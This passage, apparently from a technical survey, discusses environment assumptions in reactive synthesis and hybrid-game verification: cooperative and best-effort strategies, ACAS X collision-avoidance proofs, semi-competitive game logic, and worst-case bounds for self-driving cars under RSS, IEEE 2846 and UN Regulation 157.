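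Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to the synthesis tool slugs. In the resulting strategy, the first robot waits until the second has left the lower half of the maze, then moves into one of the corners the second must visit and stays there. If the second robot does not set off at once, the first parks in the passage instead. Neither completes its rounds, but the proof is correct because the second robot has failed to do what the specification assumed. According to the paper, tools regularly produce such strategies.

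A system can also cause a person to violate its environment assumptions. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) gives the example of a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to those the pilot applies. Its specification guarantees a smooth flight as long as the pilot's inputs are well behaved. A stabiliser that provoked the pilot into jerky movements would satisfy that specification, because the assumption about the pilot would no longer hold.

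### After an assumption has failed

A violated assumption can release a system from its guarantees even when the system did not cause the violation. In another example from Bloem and colleagues, an air traffic system has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more do, the assumption is false for the whole run, so the formula is true whatever the system does next. A synthesis tool may therefore build a system that stops serving planes altogether after that point.

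A synthesis tool may produce a system that stops working once an environment assumption fails. Suppose that a system answers two kinds of request but can never grant both at once, and the specification assumes that they never arrive together. If they do arrive together, even once, a system that ignores all further requests still satisfies the formula. A tool that minimizes circuit size could well produce this system, because ignoring requests takes little hardware.

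### Four goals

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesised system:

- **Be correct.** Fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy.** Fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when an assumption has failed.
- **Never give up.** If no strategy can secure the guarantees against every environment, try to fulfil them when the environment allows it.
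- **Cooperate.** Let the environment keep its assumptions, or help it to, where possible.

They score the possible outcomes of a run under three attitudes. Only the order within each column matters.

| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
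| Assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Once a request has arrived, the system that never grants it is in the bottom row, which has the highest score in the standard column and the lowest in the cooperative one. The cooperative scores suit a system whose "environment" consists of other parts of the same product, because those parts' failures also count. None of the eleven approaches the paper compares achieves all four goals.

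### Can the environment keep its assumptions?

One check treats the environment as the player and the assumptions as its goal, then determines whether the environment can reach that goal whatever the system does. In the request-and-grant example it cannot, because if the system never grants, the environment cannot be both patient and persistent. If a specification passes the check, no system can force the environment to violate the assumptions. But Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and it would reject the maze, where one robot can always block the other even though they could easily take turns.

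Majumdar and colleagues instead require the system to leave the environment some way to fulfil its assumptions after every finite stretch of play. Under this requirement, the first robot lets the second pass and the two alternate for ever. The computing time grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for standard GR(1) synthesis. Like secrecy, the requirement concerns what else could have happened, so nobody can check it by inspecting single runs.

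GR(1) tools already have a partial safeguard. A system loses if it breaks one of its step-by-step rules before the environment breaks one, much as a player who fails a test in a hybrid game loses at once. This rules out the stuck machine, which breaks its rule one step after the first request. But if the guarantee requires a grant "eventually" instead of "at the next step", the safeguard no longer rules the machine out, because there is no step at which it has violated the guarantee. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) studies how to recognise specifications that permit such solutions.

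*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* ranks systems by how much they achieve alone and how much help they need. At the highest level, the system enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees by itself. At a lower level, it secures the guarantees if the assumptions hold, and always leaves the environment a way to satisfy them. Lower still, it can enforce neither, but keeps open some future in which both hold. The algorithm builds a system at the highest level it can reach, and the system moves up if the environment helps. This approach addresses all four goals and has the same doubly exponential worst-case complexity as standard synthesis. However, each level is either reached or not, so the ranking does not distinguish a slight violation from a complete one.

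### Guarantees that degrade gracefully

Robust synthesis measures how badly the environment and the system each break their rules, for instance by counting the steps at which a rule fails, and looks for a system whose violations stay in proportion to the environment's. If the environment breaks its rules by making a double request, a system that drops one request and then carries on has one bad step, while a system that shuts down has another at every later request. A related idea, k-resilience, requires the system to keep all its guarantees despite up to k environment violations, provided that the quiet periods in between are long enough for it to recover.

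Counting does not work for guarantees that something will eventually happen, since an observer who has not yet seen the event may not have waited long enough. It is also a poor measure of physical harm, because the collision may happen in a single bad step. For the corridor robot, a more useful degraded guarantee would limit the speed at contact according to how far the person exceeds V.

Bloem and colleagues also describe controllers that hand over to a human. Such a controller calls the operator only if the environment is following a strategy that would defeat the controller, and does so a few steps before a violation could occur. This approach also assumes that the operator can respond in time.

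### Components from different suppliers

Assume-guarantee synthesis designs two components together but allows either supplier to replace its component later. The pair must satisfy both components' specifications, φ₁ and φ₂. The first component must also satisfy φ₂ → φ₁ alongside any version of the second, and the second must satisfy φ₁ → φ₂ alongside any version of the first.

In the example from Bloem and colleagues, component 1 must send a signal infinitely often, but never at two steps in a row. Component 2 must repeat each signal one step later. If component 1 happens to signal every third step, component 2 could run on a timer with the same rhythm. The pair would work until somebody installed a version of component 1 that signals every second step. A component 2 that reads the signal and copies it works with every version.

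If we add a rule that component 2 may never be silent for two steps in a row, a matched pair still exists, in which component 1 signals at every second step. But component 1's specification also allows it to signal less often, and then component 2 cannot obey both of its rules, so assume-guarantee synthesis has no solution. It is useful to know this before the two suppliers sign separate contracts, because the remedy is to change component 1's specification to require a signal at every second step.

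### When no strategy wins against every environment

A robot has to build an arch out of blocks on a table that it shares with a person, who can take the arch apart at any time. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, use this example to show where standard synthesis fails. No strategy guarantees success whatever the person does, so the tool reports "unrealizable" and returns nothing, even though a robot that stacks blocks is plainly doing better than one that sits still.

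*Best-Effort Synthesis*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, defines best-effort strategies using the game-theoretic idea of dominance. Strategy σ₁ dominates σ₂ if it reaches the goal against every environment where σ₂ does, and strictly dominates σ₂ if it also reaches the goal against at least one environment where σ₂ fails. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it. The comparison covers only environments that satisfy the stated assumption, which must be one that an environment can satisfy whatever the robot does.

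A best-effort strategy always exists. In winning situations, where the robot can force success, the strategy follows a plan that does so. In pending situations, where the robot cannot force success but some behaviour of the environment would let it succeed, the strategy follows a plan that works if the environment helps. In lost situations, where success is impossible, the strategy may do anything.

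Suppose a rival strategy first departs from the original strategy in a pending situation. Because the environment can respond differently to different actions, some possible environment lets the original succeed and makes the rival fail, so the rival does not dominate the original. The rival cannot do better in a winning situation, where the original already succeeds against every environment, or in a lost one, where no strategy succeeds.

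If a winning strategy exists from the start, it strictly dominates every strategy that fails against even one environment. The best-effort strategies are then exactly the winning ones, so an engineer who asks for a best-effort strategy still gets a winning one.

Aminof and colleagues prove that best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same worst-case complexity as standard synthesis. The time can grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the formulas, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compares three implementations, the fastest of which outperformed existing tools that look only for winning strategies. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) finds the same complexity for groups of agents, whether they seek winning or best-effort strategies.

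An environment assumption must restrict the environments under consideration, not become part of the goal. Aminof and colleagues illustrate this with the Star Wars robot C-3PO, who has to load boxes at a space port, at most 30 kilograms per step. The port dismantles him if he stops while boxes are waiting or hasn't finished when the ship leaves. He wants to survive until a friend rescues him. A best-effort strategy under these rules keeps him loading.

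The goal could instead be the implication "if the port follows its rules, I survive until the rescue", with every possible port allowed. One such port starts with 40 kilograms of boxes. If C-3PO idles, it breaks its rules and spares him, which makes the implication true. If he works, it sends the ship off early and dismantles him, all within its rules, which makes the implication false. Because of this port, no strategy that starts with work dominates one that starts with idling. Some best-effort strategies for the implication therefore start with idling, which guarantees his destruction under the real rules.

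Brenguier and colleagues also apply dominance to the environment. They assume that an environment with a goal avoids strategies that are dominated for that goal. Under this assumption, the environment won't block the system if it could do so only by ruining its own chances. This can replace a written assumption about the environment's behaviour, but the engineer has to know the environment's goal.

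### Hostile, helpful and fair outcomes

Automated planning has three older ways of handling uncertain outcomes. Suppose the hospital robot has to get through a door that might not open when the robot presses the button.

| Plan | Outcomes are | What the plan must achieve | At the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Hostile | The goal, whatever happens | No such plan, since the door may never open |
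| Weak, or cooperative | Helpful | The goal, for at least one series of outcomes | Press once and hope |
| Strong-cyclic | Fair | The goal stays within reach after every outcome | Press until the door opens |

Fairness means that if the robot keeps trying the same action in the same situation, every possible outcome occurs again and again. Randomness is one way to justify this assumption. If each press of the button has at least some fixed probability of opening the door, repeated pressing will eventually open it with probability one. But if someone has locked the door, the robot will keep pressing for ever, and no finite number of failed attempts can prove that the assumption was wrong.

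Fairness helps with goals the robot must eventually reach, but it works against safety. If every trip through the doorway could end with the robot clipping someone, a fair environment will eventually produce that outcome.

Best-effort strategies do not assume fairness, and they can take risks that a strong-cyclic plan avoids. For example, a robot may be able to leave through a door that sometimes fails to open, or take an old lift that either delivers it or traps it for good. Taking the lift at once is a best-effort strategy, because it succeeds in an environment where the lift works on the first try and the door never opens. An engineer with good evidence that the door is only unreliable should prefer the strong-cyclic plan, which keeps trying the door until it opens.

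### Goals in tiers

A single goal also forces a choice between a modest target that the robot can guarantee and an ambitious one that it might not achieve. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, replace the single goal with a list in which each goal includes all the requirements of the one before. In their example, a cleaning robot must clean Office D, should preferably also clean Lab II, and ideally should clean the lab first. The lab is behind gates that the building manager may close at any time.

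At the start, the robot can guarantee only that it will clean the office. An adaptive strategy secures the highest tier it can guarantee and, without risking that tier, keeps open the chance of reaching the highest tier still possible. The robot therefore cleans the office by a route that avoids the gates, then goes on to the lab if the gates are open. It doesn't clean the lab first, because the manager might lock the robot in before it reached the office. A best-effort strategy for the office alone could stop after the office, while one for both rooms could start with the lab and end up cleaning neither.

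De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an adaptive strategy always exists and that the number of games to solve grows only with the square of the number of tiers. For a safety engineer, the obvious choice for the lowest tier is the safety property. If the robot can guarantee that property at the start, it remains guaranteed throughout. If it can't, the definition requires the robot to pursue the highest tier still possible with the environment's help, even where a less ambitious action would leave safety less dependent on luck. The engineer therefore has to check that the safety tier is enforceable before relying on the tiers above it.

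The method uses one model of the environment, though a suggested extension would use several. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) had already solved the single-goal problem for several assumptions, even contradictory ones. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) instead looks for a strategy that guarantees as many goals as possible, and lets users weight the goals. Safety should not be one of the weighted goals, because enough minor tasks could together outweigh it.

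### Using a best-effort result in a safety case

Suppose that a tool returns a best-effort strategy for "the robot is never moving at the moment of contact". The result supports three claims, all of them conditional on the environment assumption:

- If any strategy can guarantee the property from the start, this one does. The algorithm computes the winning situations along the way, so the engineer can check whether the starting point is among them. If it is, the safety case can cite an ordinary guarantee.
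- If no strategy can guarantee it, no alternative handles every environment that this strategy handles and at least one more. The robot does not needlessly throw away a chance of staying safe.
- If the robot later reaches a winning situation, because a person has stepped back for example, the property is guaranteed from then on.

A proof that a robot's strategy is best-effort does not support the claim that the robot is safe, or even probably safe. Suppose the robot must commit to one of two routes and cannot stop in time if a person steps out in front of it. This happens on one day in ten on the first route and on nine days in ten on the second. Both choices are best-effort, because for each route there is a possible environment in which only that route is clear.

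*With a Little Help from Your Friends* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2023) ranks strategies by the number of helpful moves they need from the opponent, which is a different standard from dominance. The two routes would tie on this measure too, since each needs one helpful move. Choosing between them requires evidence about how people behave.

The result also guarantees nothing once the environment has broken the assumption. Aminof and colleagues give an example in which a best-effort strategy is then not required to do anything. A safety case that uses such a strategy in non-winning situations needs separate evidence about how often the robot gets into them, how often people then help, and how much harm follows when they do not.

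## Other pilots as opponents or partners

Two pilots on a collision course have good reason to help each other, because neither wants to crash. Researchers have modelled the other pilot as someone who flies in a straight line, as an opponent, and most recently as a partner with separate goals.

Most of this work concerns ACAS X, a collision avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot of the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) to change or maintain vertical speed. The system is meant to prevent near misses, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

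### An intruder that flies straight

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that defines 29,212,664 regions, which is too many to verify directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead worked out a safe region R for each advisory, and then compared these regions with the table. In simplified form, their theorem is

R → [((keep ∪ (new; ?R)); a := ∗; motion)∗] no near miss.

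The system keeps its current advisory or issues a new one that passes the test R. The pilot then picks an acceleration a. The motion continues only while the pilot complies, by flying at the advised vertical speed or accelerating towards it at no less than aₘᵢₙ, normally a quarter of gravity (g/4). The box covers every compliant manoeuvre.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and closing head-on at 1,000 knots, and ACAS X issues an advisory for the ownship to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4, the ownship is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft start more than about 1.6 nautical miles apart. If the pilot first flies level for the five-second reaction time the specification allows, that distance grows to about 3.0 nautical miles.

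This calculation relies on the intruder flying straight. Jeannin and colleagues fixed the intruder's vertical speed and the horizontal velocity of the two aircraft relative to each other, and they acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the theorem, adds that the theorem depends on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time. The comparison with the table still found cases where ACAS X's advice conflicted with the safe regions. Such a conflict does not prove that a collision could happen, because the regions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

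### An intruder that makes its own decisions

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, turned the encounter into a hybrid game. They don't suppose that the intruder wants to crash. Their reason is that two pilots who both want to avoid a collision may choose manoeuvres that conflict. For an intruder that can change its vertical speed, the game is roughly

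R → [(advisory; (aₒ := ∗; ?(−aₘₐₓ ≤ aₒ ≤ aₘₐₓ))ᵈ; (aᵢ := ∗; ?(−c ≤ aᵢ ≤ c); motion)∗)∗] no near miss.

The ownship is Demon and picks only its own acceleration aₒ. The intruder picks aᵢ afterwards and may change it any number of times before the ownship can respond. This order is realistic because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The intruder's side also picks the advisory, so the theorem covers every advisory that passes the test R.

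In the 2016 theorem, every compliant response by the ownship's pilot was safe, but here the pilot has at least one safe response, and somebody has to make sure that the pilot flies a safe one.

In the proof, the ownship responds by accelerating at aₘᵢₙ + c until it is separating vertically from the intruder at the advised rate. It then accelerates at c, in case the intruder is still following it. This requires aₘₐₓ ≥ aₘᵢₙ + c, so the ownship must be the more manoeuvrable aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that no strategy could escape an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

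The formula for R stays the same because it describes positions and speeds relative to the intruder, but the ownship's pilot has to accelerate harder. In the head-on example, suppose the intruder also climbs, with an acceleration of c = g/8. The ownship can still escape from 1.6 nautical miles, but only if its pilot starts at 3g/8, which is 1.5 times the g/4 assumed in ACAS X. By the time it is 100 feet above the intruder, it is climbing at about 2,800 feet per minute rather than the advised 1,500. A pilot who accelerated at only g/4 would need about 2.1 nautical miles.

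Cleaveland and colleagues proved seven theorems of this kind:

| How long the advisory must be safe | What the intruder may change | Steps in the proof script | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | Nothing | 163 | 18 s |
| For ever | Vertical speed | 196 | 35 s |
| For ever | Horizontal closing speed | 242 | 35 s |
| For a limited time | Nothing | 540 | 112 s |
| For a limited time | Vertical speed | 724 | 319 s |
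| Until a safe follow-up | Nothing | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| Until a safe follow-up | Vertical speed | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

If a system issued only advisories that stay safe forever, it would have to interrupt pilots early and often, and they might start to ignore it. The last two theorems therefore accept a mild advisory if a stronger one can still restore safety later. The two limited-time theorems are intermediate steps. If no safe advisory exists when the time runs out, the game cannot continue, and the formula is vacuously true from then on.

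A manoeuvring intruder roughly doubled or tripled the checking time in the first two groups. The time fell in the last group because the authors had learned from the previous proof how to organise the cases.

The limits on the intruder matter more than the computing time. No theorem covers an intruder that manoeuvres vertically and horizontally at once, or one that turns round to chase the ownship. The games also leave out the pilot's reaction time. The last theorem caps the ownship's acceleration at a value that must exceed aₘᵢₙ + 2c, where c bounds the intruder's acceleration. That cap is usually g/2, so if aₘᵢₙ is g/4, c must be below g/8. But a pilot who obeys an ACAS X advisory accelerates at g/4 or more, so with these values the theorem excludes an intruder that is obeying an advisory of its own.

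In the games with a time limit or a follow-up advisory, the ownship also estimates how hard a manoeuvring intruder will accelerate, and the intruder has to stay within that estimate. According to Cleaveland and colleagues, the ownship can assume the worst case c, watch for an intruder that exceeds a lower estimate, agree on a limit with the intruder, or announce one.

However, the formula as printed allows an estimate of zero. The intruder then has no legal acceleration, so time cannot pass and the ownship wins without moving. The published proof avoids this by setting the estimate to c. A safety case should cite the result with the estimate fixed at c, because the formula alone does not show that the ownship can escape the intruder.

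### Two goals in one formula

Butte and Platzer consider modeling the intruder as hostile safe but unnecessarily conservative. In their semi-competitive differential game logic, each player has a goal and knows the other's. A player never loses on purpose. If several options lead to a win, the player picks one that lets the other player win too, but a player who can no longer win doesn't help the other.

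The formula ⟨α⟩(P, Q) means that Angel can achieve her goal P in the game α, given that Demon's goal is Q. The formula [α](P, Q) means that Demon can achieve Q, given that Angel's goal is P. Compare

⟨(x := 1 ∪ x := 0)ᵈ⟩ x = 1

⟨(x := 1 ∪ x := 0)ᵈ⟩(x = 1, true).

Demon picks the value of x in both formulas. The first is an ordinary zero-sum game, in which Demon wants the opposite of Angel's goal, so he picks 0 and the formula is false. In the second, Demon's goal is "true", which he achieves whatever he does. Helping Angel doesn't conflict with that goal, so he picks 1 and the formula is true. If his goal were x = 0, he would pick 0 and the formula would be false again.

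Butte and Platzer prove that every such game splits into full cooperation and full opposition:

⟨α⟩(P, Q) ↔ ⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P and Q) or ⟨α⟩P

[α](P, Q) ↔ ⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P and Q) or [α]Q.

The right-hand sides use ordinary zero-sum logic. The game α⁻ᵈ is α with every dual removed, so a single player makes all the choices. If that player can achieve both goals, Angel and Demon both win. Otherwise, each has to win against an opponent.

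Sometimes neither pilot can guarantee their own goal. Suppose two cars reach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each driver's goal is to cross while the other waits. The goals are incompatible, and neither driver can force the other to wait. If the first driver sets off, the second can no longer achieve their goal and may do anything, including driving onto the bridge. A real driver would rather lose a minute than crash, but this logic cannot express that preference because it treats each goal as either achieved or not.

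The paper's main example is about two aircraft on the ground. Angel's needs exactly 3 litres of orange juice and Demon's exactly 5 litres of tomato juice, and each player has plenty of what the other needs:

o = 0 and t = 0 → ⟨{t′ = 1}; {o′ = 1}ᵈ⟩(o = 3, t = 5).

Angel pours tomato juice into Demon's tank and decides when to stop. Then Demon does the same with orange juice for Angel. Demon needs exactly 5 litres, and Angel needs 3. Working backwards, if Demon has received exactly 5 litres, he has achieved his goal however much he pours, so he pours the 3 litres that Angel needs. If he has received any other amount, he has lost, and Angel can't rely on him to pour what she needs. She therefore pours exactly 5 litres, and both win. In a zero-sum game Angel would lose, because Demon could pour nothing.

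The cooperative half of the split, ⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P and Q), is a weak claim, like the first section's theorem about the robot at the intersection. It means only that some combination of choices satisfies both players. It becomes a guarantee only if we assume that both players will find such a combination and carry it out.

### Who controls the clock

Butte and Platzer leave collision avoidance in flight to a full case study, which would have to address how long an encounter lasts. Each player in the juice example decides when to stop pouring, but nobody decides the length of an encounter in the air. Platzer's advice for zero-sum games was to give that choice to the opponent, which isn't possible if both pilots want safety, because there is no opponent.

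Suppose two aircraft start 10 units apart and fly straight at each other, each at 1 unit per second. In the zero-sum game, Angel stops the clock after five seconds, when they meet, so Demon cannot guarantee x ≠ y. Now give both players the goal x ≠ y:

[x′ = 1, y′ = −1](x ≠ y, x ≠ y).

This formula is true because Angel is no longer trying to cause a collision. She can stop the clock at once, or after ten seconds, when the aircraft have already passed through each other. The logic checks goals only at the end of the game. If an opponent can end the game at any moment, the goal must hold at every moment, but a friendly player can choose to stop when it holds. The modeller would have to force time to pass and rule out collisions along the way.

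Adding a third player is a better solution. Butte (2026), in *Three-player Differential Game Logic*, gives each of three players a goal and lets each formula specify which coalitions it covers. Players outside a coalition may act against it. An engineer could therefore put the two pilots in a coalition, let the third player control the clock, and try to prove that the pilots can stay safe together however long the encounter lasts. Butte provides proof rules for such claims. Each claim also has an equivalent in the ordinary two-player logic, with the coalition as Angel and everyone else as Demon, and Butte uses this translation to show that the new rules are as complete as the two-player ones. An implementation in a theorem prover and case studies are still to come.

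A third player can also make help less dependable. In Butte's example, a filling station has 5 litres of fuel left, enough to get a car or a motorcycle to the next town, but not both. The attendant is happy to sell to either driver. The car driver can win in a coalition with the attendant but not alone, because the attendant might sell to the motorcyclist.

### When each pilot relies on the other

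Butte and Platzer warn that two agents who both want safety can still get into danger if each assumes that the other will avoid it. Suppose two aircraft approach at the same height. The first pilot can hold course or climb, the second can hold course or descend, and they collide only if both hold course. An engineer for the first aircraft can prove that holding course is safe by assuming that the second pilot will see this and descend. An engineer for the second can prove the same by assuming that the first pilot will climb. Both theorems are correct, but the aircraft collide if both pilots act on them.

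The logic avoids this within a single game, because the players take turns and the second sees what the first has done. The two engineers used different games, each with a different pilot moving last. In the air, both pilots may have to decide before either can see the other's decision.

In this example, a zero-sum proof is a good remedy. Each pilot can guarantee safety alone by manoeuvring, though perhaps one manoeuvre will be unnecessary. But suppose each pilot has to choose between climbing and descending, and they are safe only if they choose differently. Now neither has a choice that is safe whatever the other does, so they need an agreement about who climbs.

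Even the worst-case strategy in the ACAS X games cannot protect two aircraft from each other if both use it. If the ownship's bound on the intruder's acceleration is c, the ownship responds with an acceleration of aₘᵢₙ + c. An intruder using the same strategy with its own bound c′ may accelerate at aₘᵢₙ + c′. Both theorems apply only if aₘᵢₙ + c ≤ c′ and aₘᵢₙ + c′ ≤ c, which is impossible because aₘᵢₙ is positive.

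Two aircraft that both carry the system therefore need coordinated advice. Cleaveland and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, for assuming that two equipped aircraft will receive opposite advisories. They are right that this assumption needs evidence, but their own theorem does not remove that need.

Aircraft can collide even when their pilots are trying to avoid each other and have onboard equipment to help. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice, as Jeannin and colleagues recount.

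### Evidence about the other pilot

A cooperative proof requires the engineer to know the other pilot's whole goal, because the logic guarantees that pilot's help only if both pilots can achieve their goals. The engineer can easily argue that the other pilot wants to avoid a collision, but that pilot may also want to stay near an assigned altitude or land before the fuel runs out.

Some mistakes about goals are harmless, but overlooking one of the intruder's demands is dangerous. Butte and Platzer prove that making the players' goals easier to achieve never makes a winning player lose. An engineer can therefore assume that the intruder is more demanding than it really is, for example that it insists on staying within 300 feet of its assigned altitude. Flight plans, clearances and, for an autonomous aircraft, its specification could support such an assumption. If the proof succeeds, it also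 covers an intruder with fewer demands.

The other pilot must also be competent enough to find the joint solution and fly it in time. Butte and Platzer leave the case where players fail to cooperate for future work, and expect that such players would have to agree explicitly to cooperate. Simulator trials and recorded encounters could show how often pilots turn the wrong way or respond too late. This evidence would give a failure rate, so the safety case could establish only a probability of safety.

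The hardest premise to support is that the other pilot reasons as the model assumes. That pilot has to know the ownship's goal, see the same situation and choose a helpful option whenever one is available. If several joint solutions exist, both pilots also have to choose the same one. It's hard to see what evidence could establish all of this for two human pilots whose aircraft aren't linked. Two automated systems could use a protocol that assigns one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, and requires both to confirm the assignment before either relies on it. Engineers can verify the protocol and test it with lost and delayed messages.

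The split into cooperation and opposition also identifies the only states in which a safety case needs these premises. With the ownship as Angel, these are the states where ⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P and Q) is true and ⟨α⟩P is false, so the two pilots can succeed together but the ownship cannot succeed alone. A system that keeps the ownship out of those states can still use predictions about the other pilot to decide when to interrupt its own pilot. A wrong prediction will then result in an unnecessary or late warning, but the guarantee will still hold.

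## Limiting the opponent: worst cases in road traffic

An aircraft can often avoid states in which its safety depends on the other pilot, but a car on a busy motorway is in such a state almost all the time. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If those cars close in, the middle car cannot prevent a crash, and it could have ruled out the situation only by staying parked.

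No controller can therefore be proved safe against completely hostile drivers, so attempting such a proof can't help an engineer tell careful controllers from careless ones. To prove anything useful, the engineer has to assume limits on what the other drivers may do. This environment assumption largely determines how the car drives.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robots that move among pedestrians have the same difficulty. Trautman and Krause call it the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

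If a worst-case model assumes that each person may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, then after two seconds each could be anywhere within 3 metres of their present position. In a crowd, these circles overlap and leave the robot no free floor.

Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty about people's movements has little to do with the problem, so shrinking the circles through better prediction would not be enough. A dense crowd may have no gap even for a robot that knows exactly where everyone is about to walk. People get through because others make room for them, and Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this cooperation.

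Sometimes the model therefore has to assume that others will give way, as well as setting a lower speed limit for the opponent. Traffic law already specifies who gives way to whom, so a modeller can state that assumption fairly precisely.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye limited the worst case in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who had to allow for the extreme worst case could not drive at all, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave. RSS turns these into five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way unless others give it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid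 any accident you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the model gives a minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B).

The symbols mean:

- v and w: the present speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b: the least it will brake after that
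- B: the most the front car will brake

The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, as in the guard on the train's acceleration. The last term is the front car's braking distance.

A car that follows RSS may drive freely while the gap is larger than d. When the gap shrinks to d, the car has ρ seconds to respond, and then it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is too small. Each dangerous episode starts with just enough room to stop, so none ends in a collision. The proof extends this to the whole journey by induction. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked version of the proof in KeYmaera X.

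Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 1 second, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during it, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. It covers at most 31.5 metres while responding and another 136.1 while braking, for a total of 167.6 metres. We then subtract the front car's braking distance from that total.

| What the front car may do | Front car's braking distance | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
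|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at up to 4 m/s² | 112.5 m | 55 m | about 1,800 |
| Brake at up to 8 m/s² | 56.3 m | 111 m | about 930 |
| Stop instantly | 0 m | 168 m | about 630 |

(The last column assumes cars 5 metres long that all keep exactly the required gap. The published proof requires B to be greater than b, so the first row is a limiting case. The formula still holds there because the rear car is never the slower of the two.)

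All three theorems are correct, but each assumes a different opponent, and none of them shows which opponent is on the road. If the rear car keeps a 55-metre gap and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car may hit it at about 21 metres per second despite having followed its rule. Even the opponent in the last row is restricted, since it is not allowed to reverse.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of B as a trade-off. A larger value covers more of what real drivers do, but an infinite value means treating every car ahead as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the value.

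The other numbers describe the engineer's own car, so the engineer can test or improve them. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration limit of 2 m/s². These values reduce the 111 metres in the second row to about 70 without changing the assumption about the front car.

### How standards choose the bound

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, specifies what developers of automated cars must assume about other road users. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, it lists quantities that the developer must bound, such as the braking of the car ahead or the speed of a pedestrian at a crossing.

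It does not give the numbers. A companion literature review found average walking speeds of about 1.5 metres per second at crossings and a maximum of 12.4 metres per second for people running across the road, which is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. A pedestrian 10 metres from the car's lane would reach it in nearly seven seconds at the average walking speed and in less than one second at the maximum running speed. Both speeds occur at a measurable rate, so the definition alone doesn't determine which to use.

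Two later documents extend the standard. Amendment 2846a, published in May 2026, adds lane changes and more types of road user (IEEE, 2026). IEEE 3321, a recommended practice from April 2025, describes how to choose and validate values for different performance targets. IEEE states that 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. The eight voting members of the working group are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators sometimes attend as observers. The people who decide what a car may assume about other road users therefore work largely for firms that would have to build more cautious cars if the assumptions were harsher.

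Regulators have set some numbers themselves. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation treats a cut-in, in which another car merges suddenly in front, as preventable if three conditions hold:

- The other car is slower and keeps its speed.
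- Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking.
- At that moment, the time to collision is more than u/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where u is the closing speed in metres per second.

The last condition allows for a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds to collision, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The automated car must therefore avoid the crash if the other car cuts in 12 metres ahead, but at 11 metres it need only do what it can to reduce the risk.

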